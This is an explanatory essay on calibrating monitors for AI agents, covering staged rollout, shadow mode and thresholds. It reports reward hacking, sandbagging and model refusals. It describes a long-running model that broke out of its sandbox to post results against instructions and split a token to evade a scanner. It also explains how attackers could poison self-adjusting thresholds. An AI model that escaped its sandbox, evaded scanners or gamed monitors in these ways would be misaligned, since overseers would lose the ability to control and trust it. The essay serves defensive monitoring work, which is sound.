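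In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models as auditors on METR's (2025) labelled collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, so a developer who uses a language model as a monitor also has to decide what to do when it refuses.

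OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that the study had 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. If that ratio applies at the 5% setting and the auditor catches 98% of cases, about 3% of the runs must be harmful. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, the same auditor would raise about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

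Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors like these can't yet be relied on where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second use has a difficulty of its own. If an auditor flags a share a of all runs, the base rate is

b = (a − f) / (1 − m − f),

where f is the false positive rate and m the miss rate. Suppose the auditor flags 6% of runs and misses 2% of harmful ones. If f is 5%, the base rate is about 1.1%. If f is really 4%, the base rate is 2.1%, and if f is 6%, it is zero. An auditor can therefore measure rare misbehaviour only if someone has measured its false positive rate very precisely on the same kind of traffic.

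People had checked 1,014 of METR's harmless transcripts. Another 8,229 were only presumed harmless, and METR expected about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would make about 494 of the transcripts harmful. A developer who used the 8,229 to set a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would allow 411 alarms. With a good auditor, all 411 could be real misbehaviour, and the threshold would then be much too high.

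The collection also allows a rough comparison between staged and spontaneous behaviour. Researchers staged most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task, then removing the instruction from the transcript. At least some of the reward hacking arose without prompting. The auditors did better on the reward hacking than on the sandbagging, whereas auto mode had done better on synthetic leaks than on real overeager actions. In both comparisons, the behaviours differ in more than whether they were staged. METR also found some of the unprompted misbehaviour through keyword searches and unusual scores, which favours cases that leave obvious evidence.

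## Introducing a monitor in stages

Because a monitor's error rates vary so much from test to test, developers need a way to limit the damage when a forecast is wrong. One way is to introduce the monitor in stages. Developers can run it on recorded traces, then run it on live traffic without letting it act, then use it to protect staff or volunteers, then let it block actions in a small share of traffic, and finally let it block them in all traffic.

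### Replaying recorded traffic

A developer whose older agent is already in use can run a new monitor on that agent's recorded traces and count the alarms. The traces contain real users' requests but the old agent's actions, so the alarm rate may change if a new agent launches together with the monitor.

To deal with this, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. A language model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The graders do much the same job as a reviewing monitor, so the comparison also indicates how well replay can forecast a monitor's alarm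 rate.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The team predicted the rates for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes. In 11 of 20 categories, replay was closer to the real rate than assuming no change from the previous model. Among the categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

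The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A team that had planned for 10 such alarms a day would have received about 210. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay setup and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. A developer can check for this problem before launch by replaying the old agent on its own traffic. If the replayed alarm rate differs from the recorded one, the setup is causing the difference.

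Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tool outputs for coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. Few developers without an earlier agent will have those records. Public chat logs are a weaker substitute. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for forecasts from recent private traffic, and the test covered only chat.

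### Shadow mode and use by staff

Shadow mode, which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure their 0.05% flag rate, lets a developer learn how often a monitor would interrupt users without interrupting any. The agent also continues after each alarm, so the log contains every alarm in the run, including those that blocking would have hidden. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, part of the manual for a widely used set of web firewall rules, describes the same problem in firewalls. If the firewall rejects a request early, later rules never examine it, so fixing one false alarm can reveal others.

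Shadow mode doesn't prevent harm, and it can't show what an agent does after the monitor blocks it. In Ray's trial, a few attacks succeeded only because the monitor had blocked an earlier action. The logs also need protection. Firewall alerts can contain users' passwords (OWASP CRS, *False Positives and Tuning*), and an agent's traces may contain whole files.

Limited use by staff can expose behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but a benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for using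 a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them at run time.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trace instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, so it restored limited access. These replays are better evidence than invented attacks because the failures had really happened. But OpenAI published no counts, and it had designed the safeguards in response to those same failures. A replayed agent also doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour, so a run without an alarm may contain no misbehaviour.

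Staff use is a poor guide to customers' false alarms, for the same reasons as other proxy data. Volunteers are more like customers, but they are self-selected. For example, auto mode began as an optional preview and later became the default. The people who turned it on early may have had safer work or more patience than those who started using it once it was the default.

### Blocking in a small share of traffic

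The firewall rules have a setting for gradual enforcement. OWASP CRS's *Sampling Mode* suggests applying the rules to 1% of requests, then 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally all of them. If alarms accumulate, the operator sets the share to zero, which is quicker than removing the firewall. The rules offer little security while the share is low.

The firewall applies its rules to a random sample of requests. An agent monitor should cover randomly chosen sessions or users instead. If it checked a random 10% of actions, each retry of a blocked command would have a 90% chance of getting through. Random assignment by session also lets the developer fairly compare whether protected sessions finish fewer tasks than unprotected ones, which isn't possible in shadow mode.

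### Starting permissive and tightening

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website. Each rule that matches a request adds points to the request's score, usually 5 for a rule that detects an attack, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. OWASP CRS recommends aiming for a threshold of 5, but for new installations it describes a common practice of starting with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lowering it gradually.

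The security specialist Christian Folini developed this method and explains it in netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*. At 10,000 the firewall blocks nobody, so it is in shadow mode in all but name. The operator examines the highest-scoring requests, writes exceptions for the rules that wrongly matched them, lowers the threshold, and repeats. Folini's practice data consist of 10,000 harmless requests, made with the strictest rules switched on so that they would cause many false alarms. His score counts show how many requests each threshold would block before any exceptions:

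| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 7 (0.07%) |
| 50 | 1,173 (11.7%) |
| 10 | 1,423 (14.2%) |
| 5 | 4,986 (49.9%) |

The operator could lower the threshold from 10,000 to 100 without blocking anyone in the sample by making exceptions for just seven requests. But that step adds almost no protection. More than 50 rules cover attacks on databases through SQL, and such an attack typically scores 15, 20 or somewhat more. An attack that only one rule covers scores 5. The firewall therefore doesn't start blocking ordinary attacks until late in the process, and it blocks the rarest kinds only when the threshold reaches 5.

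Folini accepts this delay because he has seen many installations fail without it. A strict firewall blocked a legitimate customer, the customer phoned a manager, and the company switched the firewall off and abandoned the project.

An operator can also tighten a working system while its existing rules continue to block. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes how to log matches from a stricter group of rules without counting them towards blocking. Once the operator has dealt with the new false alarms, the stricter rules start to count too. For an agent, this would mean running a stricter monitor in shadow mode beside the one already in force.

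### Starting strict and relaxing

Developers of coding agents have often started with strict controls instead and loosened them later. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, before auto mode the agent by default asked users to approve every file write and shell command. OpenAI also made the first version of its new safeguards for the long-running model deliberately conservative, then tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

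A strict start lets people review risky actions before they run, and the developer can use each approval or refusal as a label for calibration. The labels get worse as people tire. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused far fewer dangerous requests late in a session. Tight permissions also limit what the developer can learn. An agent that can't send email provides no evidence about how it would use email, so a month without incidents under tight permissions is no reason to relax them all at once.

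Teams can relax oversight further for some actions than for others. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode for most of their work. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid recursive deletes, which erase a folder and everything in it. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, an engineer set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In all three cases, the limits apply to actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic chose these customers for its own blog, so the interviews don't show how often auto mode works well.

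### Which start is safer

A permissive start makes sense if people can reverse the harm and will find out about it in time. Suppose an agent completes 20,000 runs a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Two weeks in shadow mode would let 28 harmful runs through. If each one deletes a code branch that takes an hour to restore, restoring them all would take 28 hours of work. A strict start is safer if the harmful runs publish customers' passwords, because people who read the alarms afterwards can't undo the disclosure.

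Stricter monitoring takes more human attention. If each of those 20,000 runs contains ten actions that need approval, and each approval takes ten seconds, people would spend about 556 hours a day approving actions, compared with under six hours for 200 runs a day. Human approval therefore suits small early stages, and a developer who launches to everyone at once may have to restrict the agent's permissions instead. OWASP CRS warns that tuning the strictest rules can take many weeks, and that a company that starts blocking with them before then may end up disabling the whole system.

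Most agents take some actions that are easy to undo and some that aren't, so a developer can introduce the monitor differently for each. The monitor can watch file edits in a backed-up folder without blocking them, while payments, messages and changes to live systems need approval from the first day.

### Deciding when to move on

In a migration guide, OWASP CRS (2026) tells operators to run a new version in detection mode for at least a week before it blocks anything. A week covers both working days and weekends, but the strength of the evidence depends on the amount of traffic. A site with 200 harmless requests a day would collect 1,400 in a week. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the operator could claim only that the false positive rate is below about 0.2%.

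A rule based on the number of traces is more precise. As explained earlier, about 3,000 independent harmless traces without an alarm support a rate below 0.1%. Requiring no alarms at all would hold back many good monitors, however. A monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the ceiling, would fail that test 78% of the time. Allowing a few false alarms in a larger sample is fairer. The times in this table assume 20,000 harmless runs a day:

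| False alarms allowed | Harmless traces needed | Chance that a monitor with a 0.05% rate passes | Time in shadow mode on all traffic | Time when blocking in 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 4 hours | 15 days |
| 1 | 4,700 | 32% | 6 hours | 24 days |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 13 hours | 53 days |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | 20 hours | 85 days |

The developer should measure the false positive rate in shadow mode and use the 1% stage to find out how agents and users react to being blocked. A few hours of traffic would be too little, because it might all come from one time zone or a few heavy users. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models.

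The developer also has to choose a row before starting. A monitor whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing any single row, but that chance rises to about 13% if the developer checks the results at all four points and moves on at the first pass.

A workable rule for leaving shadow mode could have four conditions, all written down beforehand:

- the stage has lasted at least a week and reached the planned number of traces;
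- false alarms, counted by someone who has read every alarm, are within the limit;
- the monitor still catches the staged attacks and past incidents that it caught before;
- reviewers are keeping up, and could handle the alarms expected at the next stage.

The team should also decide which events will send the monitor back a stage, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model.

### Why quiet weeks say little about misses

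None of those conditions involves the number of weeks without an incident. OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. That is good news, but a poor monitor could easily have the same record.

If n runs take place, a share b of them is harmful, the monitor misses a share m of those, and people notice a share q of the misses, then

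chance of no noticed miss ≈ e^(−n × b × m × q).

Take a staff trial with 500 runs a day for three weeks, or 10,500 runs, in which one run in 10,000 is harmful. The trial will contain about one harmful run. The chance that it passes without a known incident is:

| Harmful runs the monitor misses | If people notice every miss | If people notice one miss in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 59% | 90% |
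| 100% | 35% | 81% |

Even a monitor that catches nothing would probably have no recorded incidents if people noticed only a fifth of its misses. To show that the miss rate is below 10% from the absence of incidents alone, the developer would need about 300,000 incident-free runs, which would take 600 days at this pace. This assumes that people notice every miss and that the developer knows the base rate. If the base rate is unknown, the absence of incidents could mean that harm is rarer than expected.

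Replay can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

Developers can estimate a monitor's miss rate much faster with staged attacks than by waiting for real ones. If the monitor catches all 59 attacks in a test, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind, and the test might take a day. They can continue such tests at every stage by planting attacks among the live traces that reviewers see.

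### Attacks during the learning period

A developer's baseline traffic may include attacks, and an anomaly detector trained on it will treat similar attacks as normal. People who tune a monitor by hand can make the same mistake. In a workshop, Folini once demonstrated how to write an exception for a false positive, but the alarm used as the example turned out to come from a real attack.

Unnoticed harm in the baseline also pushes the threshold too high, as it does in proxy traffic. Suppose an agent regularly borrows colleagues' credentials, and the 30 traces in which it does so get the highest scores in shadow mode. A threshold that allows ten alarms on that traffic will miss 20 of those 30 traces.

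In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues developed a way to clean the training data of network anomaly detectors without labels. They assumed that each attack is concentrated in a short period. They cut about 500 hours of traffic into slices of three to five hours and trained a small model on each slice. They then ran every model on every packet and removed packets from the training set if too many models classified them as abnormal.

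With 100 slices of five hours, an attack that lasted 20 hours would contaminate about five of the small models. The other 95 would find it abnormal. In general, if an attack contaminates a share N of the models, voting removes it only if

1 − N > V,

where V is the largest share of "abnormal" votes that a packet can receive and still stay in the training set. A low V removes longer attacks, but it also removes harmless traffic that is merely rare, which the finished detector will then flag. Cleaning raised the average detection rate fivefold in Cretu and colleagues' experiments.

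The method fails when an attack persists through most of the learning period, because most of the small models then learn it as normal. Cretu and colleagues suggest that sites exchange models of what each has found abnormal, so that one site can recognise an attack that has become routine at another. An agent's bad habit is likely to persist in the same way, since it comes from the model and is present from the first day. Comparing the agent's traces from different weeks would therefore not reveal the habit, but comparing them with a different model's traces might.

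Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) also trains several models on parts of the data, but divides the data randomly instead of by time and looks for examples on which the models disagree. Many cleaning methods require the share of the data that is contaminated as an input, which a developer does not know before launch. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) does not require it. It trains a network to reproduce its input, measures how well it reproduces each example early in training, and removes the examples with unusual results. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, leave the detector trained on contaminated data unchanged and correct its scores during use with evidence from a second source, such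 as another detector.

Checking by hand isn't a complete solution either. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, notes that even rigorous manual screening misses some defective examples. Its method reached an AUROC above 0.99 on product images even with a noise ratio of 40% in the training data. Unlike a defective part, though, an attacker who knows that a monitor is in its learning period may deliberately try to look normal.

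### Making early errors cheap

A developer who expects a monitor to make mistakes in the first weeks can limit the harm by sending suspicious actions to a slower, more reliable check instead of blocking them. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a tool that used a small model to review each action. The tool approved the routine 90% automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Cretu and colleagues processed suspicious packets on a closely watched copy of the server to check whether they contained a real attack, so a false alarm caused only a delay.

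The threshold can be lower when false alarms waste less time. Suppose a miss does as much harm as losing 30,000 minutes of work. If a false alarm ends a task and wastes 30 minutes, then under the cost rule the monitor should flag actions with a probability of harm above about 1 in 1,000. If a false alarm only pauses the session for a minute, as it might when OpenAI's new monitor asks the user to review the action, the threshold falls to about 1 in 30,000. The lower threshold helps only if users examine the action before they click "continue".

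A refusal can also include a reason, so that an agent with a legitimate task can find a permitted way to do it. The Gusto engineer who checks infrastructure work by hand told Vorwerck that when auto mode did step in, it gave a reason that made sense. But OpenAI's long-running model used a refusal to work out how to get past the scanner. A safer refusal would probably name the rule the action broke without revealing what triggered the detection, and the monitor would treat another attempt at the same goal as more suspicious than the first.

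Limits on what the agent can reach still prevent damage when the monitor misses something. If the agent's credentials can only read a database, a missed command can't delete it. Gusto sends its agents' requests to outside tools through a controlled gateway, so the agents' permissions are already narrow before auto mode checks anything. Anthropic also recommended isolated environments when it first released auto mode. Such limits reduce the harm from a miss while the miss rate is still unknown, and the developer can lift them one at a time.

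## Revising the threshold after launch

After launch, reviewers start to produce the labels that the developer previously had to approximate. Because they mostly read flagged traces, the developer soon learns how many alarms are false but almost nothing about what the monitor misses.

Developers can use the labels from reviewed alarms to work out what a higher threshold would do. Suppose the threshold is 7, and last month's alarms with scores between 7 and 8 included 400 false alarms and 3 correct ones. A threshold of 8 would have spared reviewers 403 alarms and missed three harmful actions. The developer can't make the same calculation for a threshold of 6, because nobody has read the traces that scored between 6 and 7. A developer that revises its threshold using only reviewed alarms will therefore tend to raise it, even if many harmful actions score just below the current one.

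The team has to read some traces that raised no alarm, because reading more alarms doesn't solve this problem. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for companies that compare customer-service systems by having a language model score every transcript and people audit some of them. If the scores influence which transcripts people audit, a simple average over the audited transcripts can stay wrong even with unlimited audits.

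### Reading a weighted sample of unflagged actions

Suppose a monitor lets 1,000,000 actions through each day and 20 of them are harmful. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of these actions each day, they will find one harmful action every 50 days on average.

Video and image platforms have the same difficulty when they estimate how much of their content breaks a rare rule. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes YouTube's solution, and Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Both give items with higher risk scores a greater chance of review, then correct for the uneven selection. For a monitor, the correction is

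estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the misses that reviewers find,

where πᵢ is the probability that action i was in the sample. If reviewers read 600 of the 10,000 actions that scored just below the threshold, each had a 6% chance of selection, so each miss they find there stands for about 17. The estimate is right on average because every miss has probability πᵢ of adding 1/πᵢ to the sum.

The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 reviews a day on an invented set of unflagged actions:

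| | Actions | Misses | Random review | Mostly high scores | Best for estimating the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 12 | 10 reviews | 600 | 130 |
| Middling scores | 90,000 | 5 | 90 | 300 | 250 |
| Low scores | 900,000 | 3 | 900 | 100 | 620 |
| Misses found per day | | | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Standard error after a year, in misses per day | | | 7.4 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

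Concentrating reviews on high-scoring actions finds 37 times as many misses as random review, but it gives a worse estimate of the total number of misses. Reviewers read so few low-scoring actions that a single miss found among them counts as 9,000 in the estimate. The last column follows Liu's rule, which makes an action's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its probability of being harmful. This finds fewer misses but halves the error. A team should concentrate on high scores if it wants examples for improving its monitor, and spread its reviews more widely if it wants to know its miss rate.

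If reviewers also confirm 180 correct alarms a day, 20 misses a day make the miss rate 10%. After a year of reviews by Liu's rule, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6% to 14%. These reviews take far less work than random sampling of all traffic. A formula in *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) implies that reviewers would need about 180,000 random labels to measure the same miss rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

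The team doesn't know at the start how likely harm is at each score, and attackers may learn to score low. Marchant and Rubinstein update the selection probabilities in stages as labels arrive. Liu suggests drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample uniformly at random. At 10%, no finding can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a purely random sample. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that every item has some chance of selection.

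Even so, the calculated interval can be too narrow. Under the plan in the last column, reviewers would find no low-scoring misses in almost half of all years. In those years, neither the estimate nor the interval would account for the three low-scoring misses that occur each day. Liu warns that standard intervals fail when some groups contain few positive cases, and that weighting makes this worse by sampling those groups less often.

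Labelling mistakes can outnumber real cases of rare harm, just as a monitor's false alarms can. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless actions as misses, the team would estimate about 1,020 misses a day when there are only 20. But in the sample they review, they would report only about one mistaken miss a day, so a second person can check every finding. Pinterest similarly has experts check the findings that most affect an estimate before accepting that a sudden rise is real.

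Unfinished reviews can also bias the estimate. Liu notes that if harmful items take longer to verify, an estimate that ignores pending cases will be too low. Suspicious agent runs may well take longer to judge than routine ones, so the team should wait until few cases are pending before making the estimate.

### What planted attacks add

Weighted review is slow, but it can uncover kinds of harm that nobody anticipated. Planting staged attacks among the live traces covers only known kinds but is faster. If the team plants 200 a week and the miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, weekly misses will go from about 20 to about 40, which is hard to overlook.

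If the monitor still catches 90% of planted attacks while the estimated number of real misses climbs, the planted attacks probably no longer resemble the real ones. If the monitor suddenly misses planted attacks that it used to catch, something in the monitor or its inputs has changed, and the team can find this out without waiting for a real incident.

The team has to tag planted traces so that it can exclude them from incident counts and from the data used to set the next threshold. If planted traces stayed in that data, they would push the threshold up, as undetected harm in proxy traffic does.

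### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A language model can label far more traces than people can, but its mistakes would bias the result. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human labels to correct for those mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = model's estimate on unreviewed cases + (human estimate − model's estimate on the same reviewed cases).

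Suppose a labelling model labels 6% of the monitor's decisions on unreviewed traces as wrong. On a random sample that people also reviewed, the model's figure is 6.5% and the human figure is 4.5%. The model overstates the error rate there by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4%. The full method multiplies both of the model's figures by a weight. If the weight is zero, the estimate uses only human labels. Zhang and colleagues choose the weight from past data, so a poor labelling model has little effect on the estimate.

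The method then tests whether performance has got worse since launch:

1. Before launch, it computes an upper confidence bound on the normal error rate from calibration data.
2. After each new batch of labels, it computes a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since launch.
3. It issues a warning when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

The developer chooses a probability for each of the two bounds. If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that the method ever issues a false warning is at most the sum of these probabilities, no matter how long the method runs or how bad the labelling model is.

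A team needs this kind of guarantee because it will check its monitor repeatedly, and each check adds to the chance of error, as with the tests for leaving shadow mode. If nothing has changed and the team applies an ordinary 5% test to all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false warning is about 19%. After 100 batches it is about 37%, and with unlimited testing a false warning is eventually certain. Zhang and colleagues use a lower bound that holds at every step simultaneously, so the team can check as often as it likes and stop at the first warning. The bound must be looser at any single step, which delays warnings about real problems.

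Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one human label and 15 model labels at each step, and allowed a 25% total chance of a false warning. In an experiment on image recognition, they gradually added noise to the pictures until the average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their method warned at about step 760. A version that used only human labels took until about step 800, and one that used no human labels never warned. In a second experiment, a small language model began receiving questions that were too hard for it. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the warnings came at about step 500 with model labels and step 530 without them.

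Model labels saved only 30 to 40 human labels in each experiment. A better labelling model gave a somewhat earlier warning, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small open model.

Zhang and colleagues did not test agent monitors, and the method would be poor at detecting a rise in rare misses. If misses increased from 20 to 200 in a million actions, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.018 percentage points, which a few hundred human labels could not reveal. The method suits more frequent errors, such as false alarms when there are too many alarms for people to read. The human labels also have to come from a random sample, not from whatever reviewers happened to read.

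Averaging the error rate over all the days since launch makes the method slow to react to late changes. If the error rate is 2% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 60 days to reach 5%, even if the team knows each day's rate exactly. The team can restart the average periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false warning.

### Thresholds that update themselves

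A developer could let a program adjust the threshold continually instead of waiting for a warning. The best-known such method comes from forecasting. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) wanted to predict a range for each day's stock-market volatility that would contain the true value 90% of the time. Ranges from an ordinary conformal method failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

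Their method, adaptive conformal inference, widens the range after each failure and narrows it slightly after each success. If α is the target error rate, aₜ the error rate for which the program currently sets its range, and errₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, then

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ controls how fast the range adapts. After T predictions, the average error rate differs from α by at most

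(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

This is true for any sequence of data, including one that an adversary chooses. Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on 12 stocks, and its success rate, averaged over about two years at a time, stayed close to 90% for all of them.

The guarantee covers only the long run. For a target of 0.1% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound takes about 200,000 predictions to shrink to 0.1 percentage points. They also proved a result about short-term accuracy, but it assumed the size of the shift was known in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes that assumption and two others.

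Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, apply the same idea directly to the threshold q:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and η is the step size. They show that adaptive conformal inference is a special case of this rule. For a monitor, each alarm raises the threshold by η(1 − α) and each trace without an alarm lowers it by ηα. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, the target alarm rate is 0.1% and η is 0.1. An alarm then raises the threshold by about 0.1, and it takes 999 traces without an alarm to bring it back down.

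Forecasters find out the next day whether their range contained the true value, but a monitor's developer usually can't tell whether an alarm was false until someone has reviewed it. Developers may therefore let the program that adjusts the threshold treat every alarm as an error, which keeps the total alarm rate constant, whatever is causing the alarms.

### How a steady alarm rate hides a surge of harm

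Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out the consequences. Adding up the rule over any period gives

alarms above target = (rise in threshold) / η.

The number of extra alarms depends only on how far the threshold has moved, not on how many harmful actions took place.

If the same monitor scores 20,000 traces a day, its target is 20 alarms a day. The threshold is near 7 when a new kind of attack begins, with 200 attacks a day that all score 8. A fixed threshold would flag all of them, and reviewers would see 220 alarms a day instead of 20. With the automatic rule, about ten extra alarms raise the threshold from 7 to 8, and most of the remaining attacks pass unflagged. Reviewers see about 30 alarms on the first day and about 20 on each later day. The monitor misses at least 170 attacks on the first day and about 180 or more on each later day, while its alarm rate stays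 close to its target.

Gradual changes are even harder to notice. If all scores drift up by 0.1 points a day, the daily alarm count rises only from 20 to 21, but after a month the threshold is three points higher. In a simulation with a target alarm rate of 10%, Atarmla found that a sudden shift of four standard deviations raised the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual shift twice as large never raised it above 14%.

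Better analysis of the scores can't always distinguish harmless drift from harm. Suppose the monitor has to tolerate harmless drift of up to 0.1 points a day in either direction. If harmless drift lowers the scores by 0.1 points a day while harm raises them by 0.2, they rise by 0.1 a day overall, which harmless drift alone could also cause. Atarmla proves that any method that uses only the scores can miss harmful drift at up to twice the speed of the harmless drift it has to tolerate. Human labels can separate the two cases because they contain information that the scores don't.

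Network security has a similar problem when the threshold depends on traffic volume. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) built a system that aimed for at most one alert a minute, so its threshold became stricter whenever traffic increased. On simulated data in which traffic nearly doubled during an attack, it flagged 0.21% of attack records with 32% precision, while a fixed threshold with the same target flagged 0.40% with 86% precision. Bridges and colleagues attribute the lower precision to how they combined the attack and background traffic, and the system still raised nearly 50 alerts when the attack began. But they acknowledge that an attacker who can flood the network could hide an attack this way, and they suggest a separate detector for surges in traffic.

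A review team that reads only the 50 highest-scoring runs each day has the same weakness. If 200 harmful runs arrive in one day, at least 150 go unread.

### Safeguards for automatic updates

The most direct safeguard is to count only confirmed false alarms as errors. A false alarm raises the threshold, a correct alarm leaves it unchanged, and each unflagged trace lowers it slightly. In the example, reviewers would confirm the 200 attacks and the threshold would stay near 7. The program has to wait for each verdict, which slows it down. A tired reviewer who dismisses a real attack will also still push the threshold up.

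An attacker can also exploit correct labels by sending many harmless requests that look suspicious. Reviewers will mark them as false alarms, and the threshold will rise before the real attack begins. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies this kind of poisoning in a network detector that learns from new traffic. It proves that an attacker who controls a limited share of the traffic can shift the detector by only a bounded amount while the false positive rate stays below a given level. It therefore recommends stopping updates when the false positive rate passes a limit.

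A minimum detection rate protects even when the labels are wrong. The developer finds the highest threshold at which the monitor still catches, say, 90% of a fixed set of attacks, and doesn't let the program raise the threshold above it. If that limit were 7.5 in the example, the monitor would still flag every attack that scored 8. The alarm rate would rise far above target, which is the right outcome because people would then investigate.

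Slower updates have limited benefit because they also prolong false alarms. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the monitor would raise about 100 extra alarms, rather than ten, before the threshold reached 8. But if a new product feature harmlessly raised every score by one point, reviewers would also face 100 extra false alarms rather than ten. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step size to a tenth of the highest recent score. This works well for forecasts, but on a monitor's scale of 0 to 10, a single alarm could then raise the threshold by almost a full point.

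Tracking the threshold over time reveals changes that are hard to see in the alarm count. Reviewers won't notice a drift that adds one alarm a day, but they can easily see on a chart that the threshold has risen by three points in a month. The program could propose a new threshold each week, and a person could decide whether to adopt it after reading a sample of the traces that would no longer trigger an alarm.

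A developer can also keep the threshold fixed and treat an unexpected alarm rate as evidence that the calibration is out of date. Bridges and colleagues applied this check to a detector on an office network. The detector's statistical model predicted two alerts over the test period, but the detector raised more than 60, which showed that the model fitted the traffic badly. A threshold that adjusted automatically would have reduced the number of alerts and hidden the poor fit.

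To recalibrate, the team can reapply the rule that Schirmer and colleagues used to set a threshold before launch, this time to reviewed live traces. The sample has to include traces that raised no alarm. The harmless traces that did raise one are the highest-scoring, so using them alone would make ordinary use look far more suspicious than it is. If only the mix of tasks has changed, it may be enough to reweight the old traces using weighted conformal prediction.

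### Changes that void the calibration

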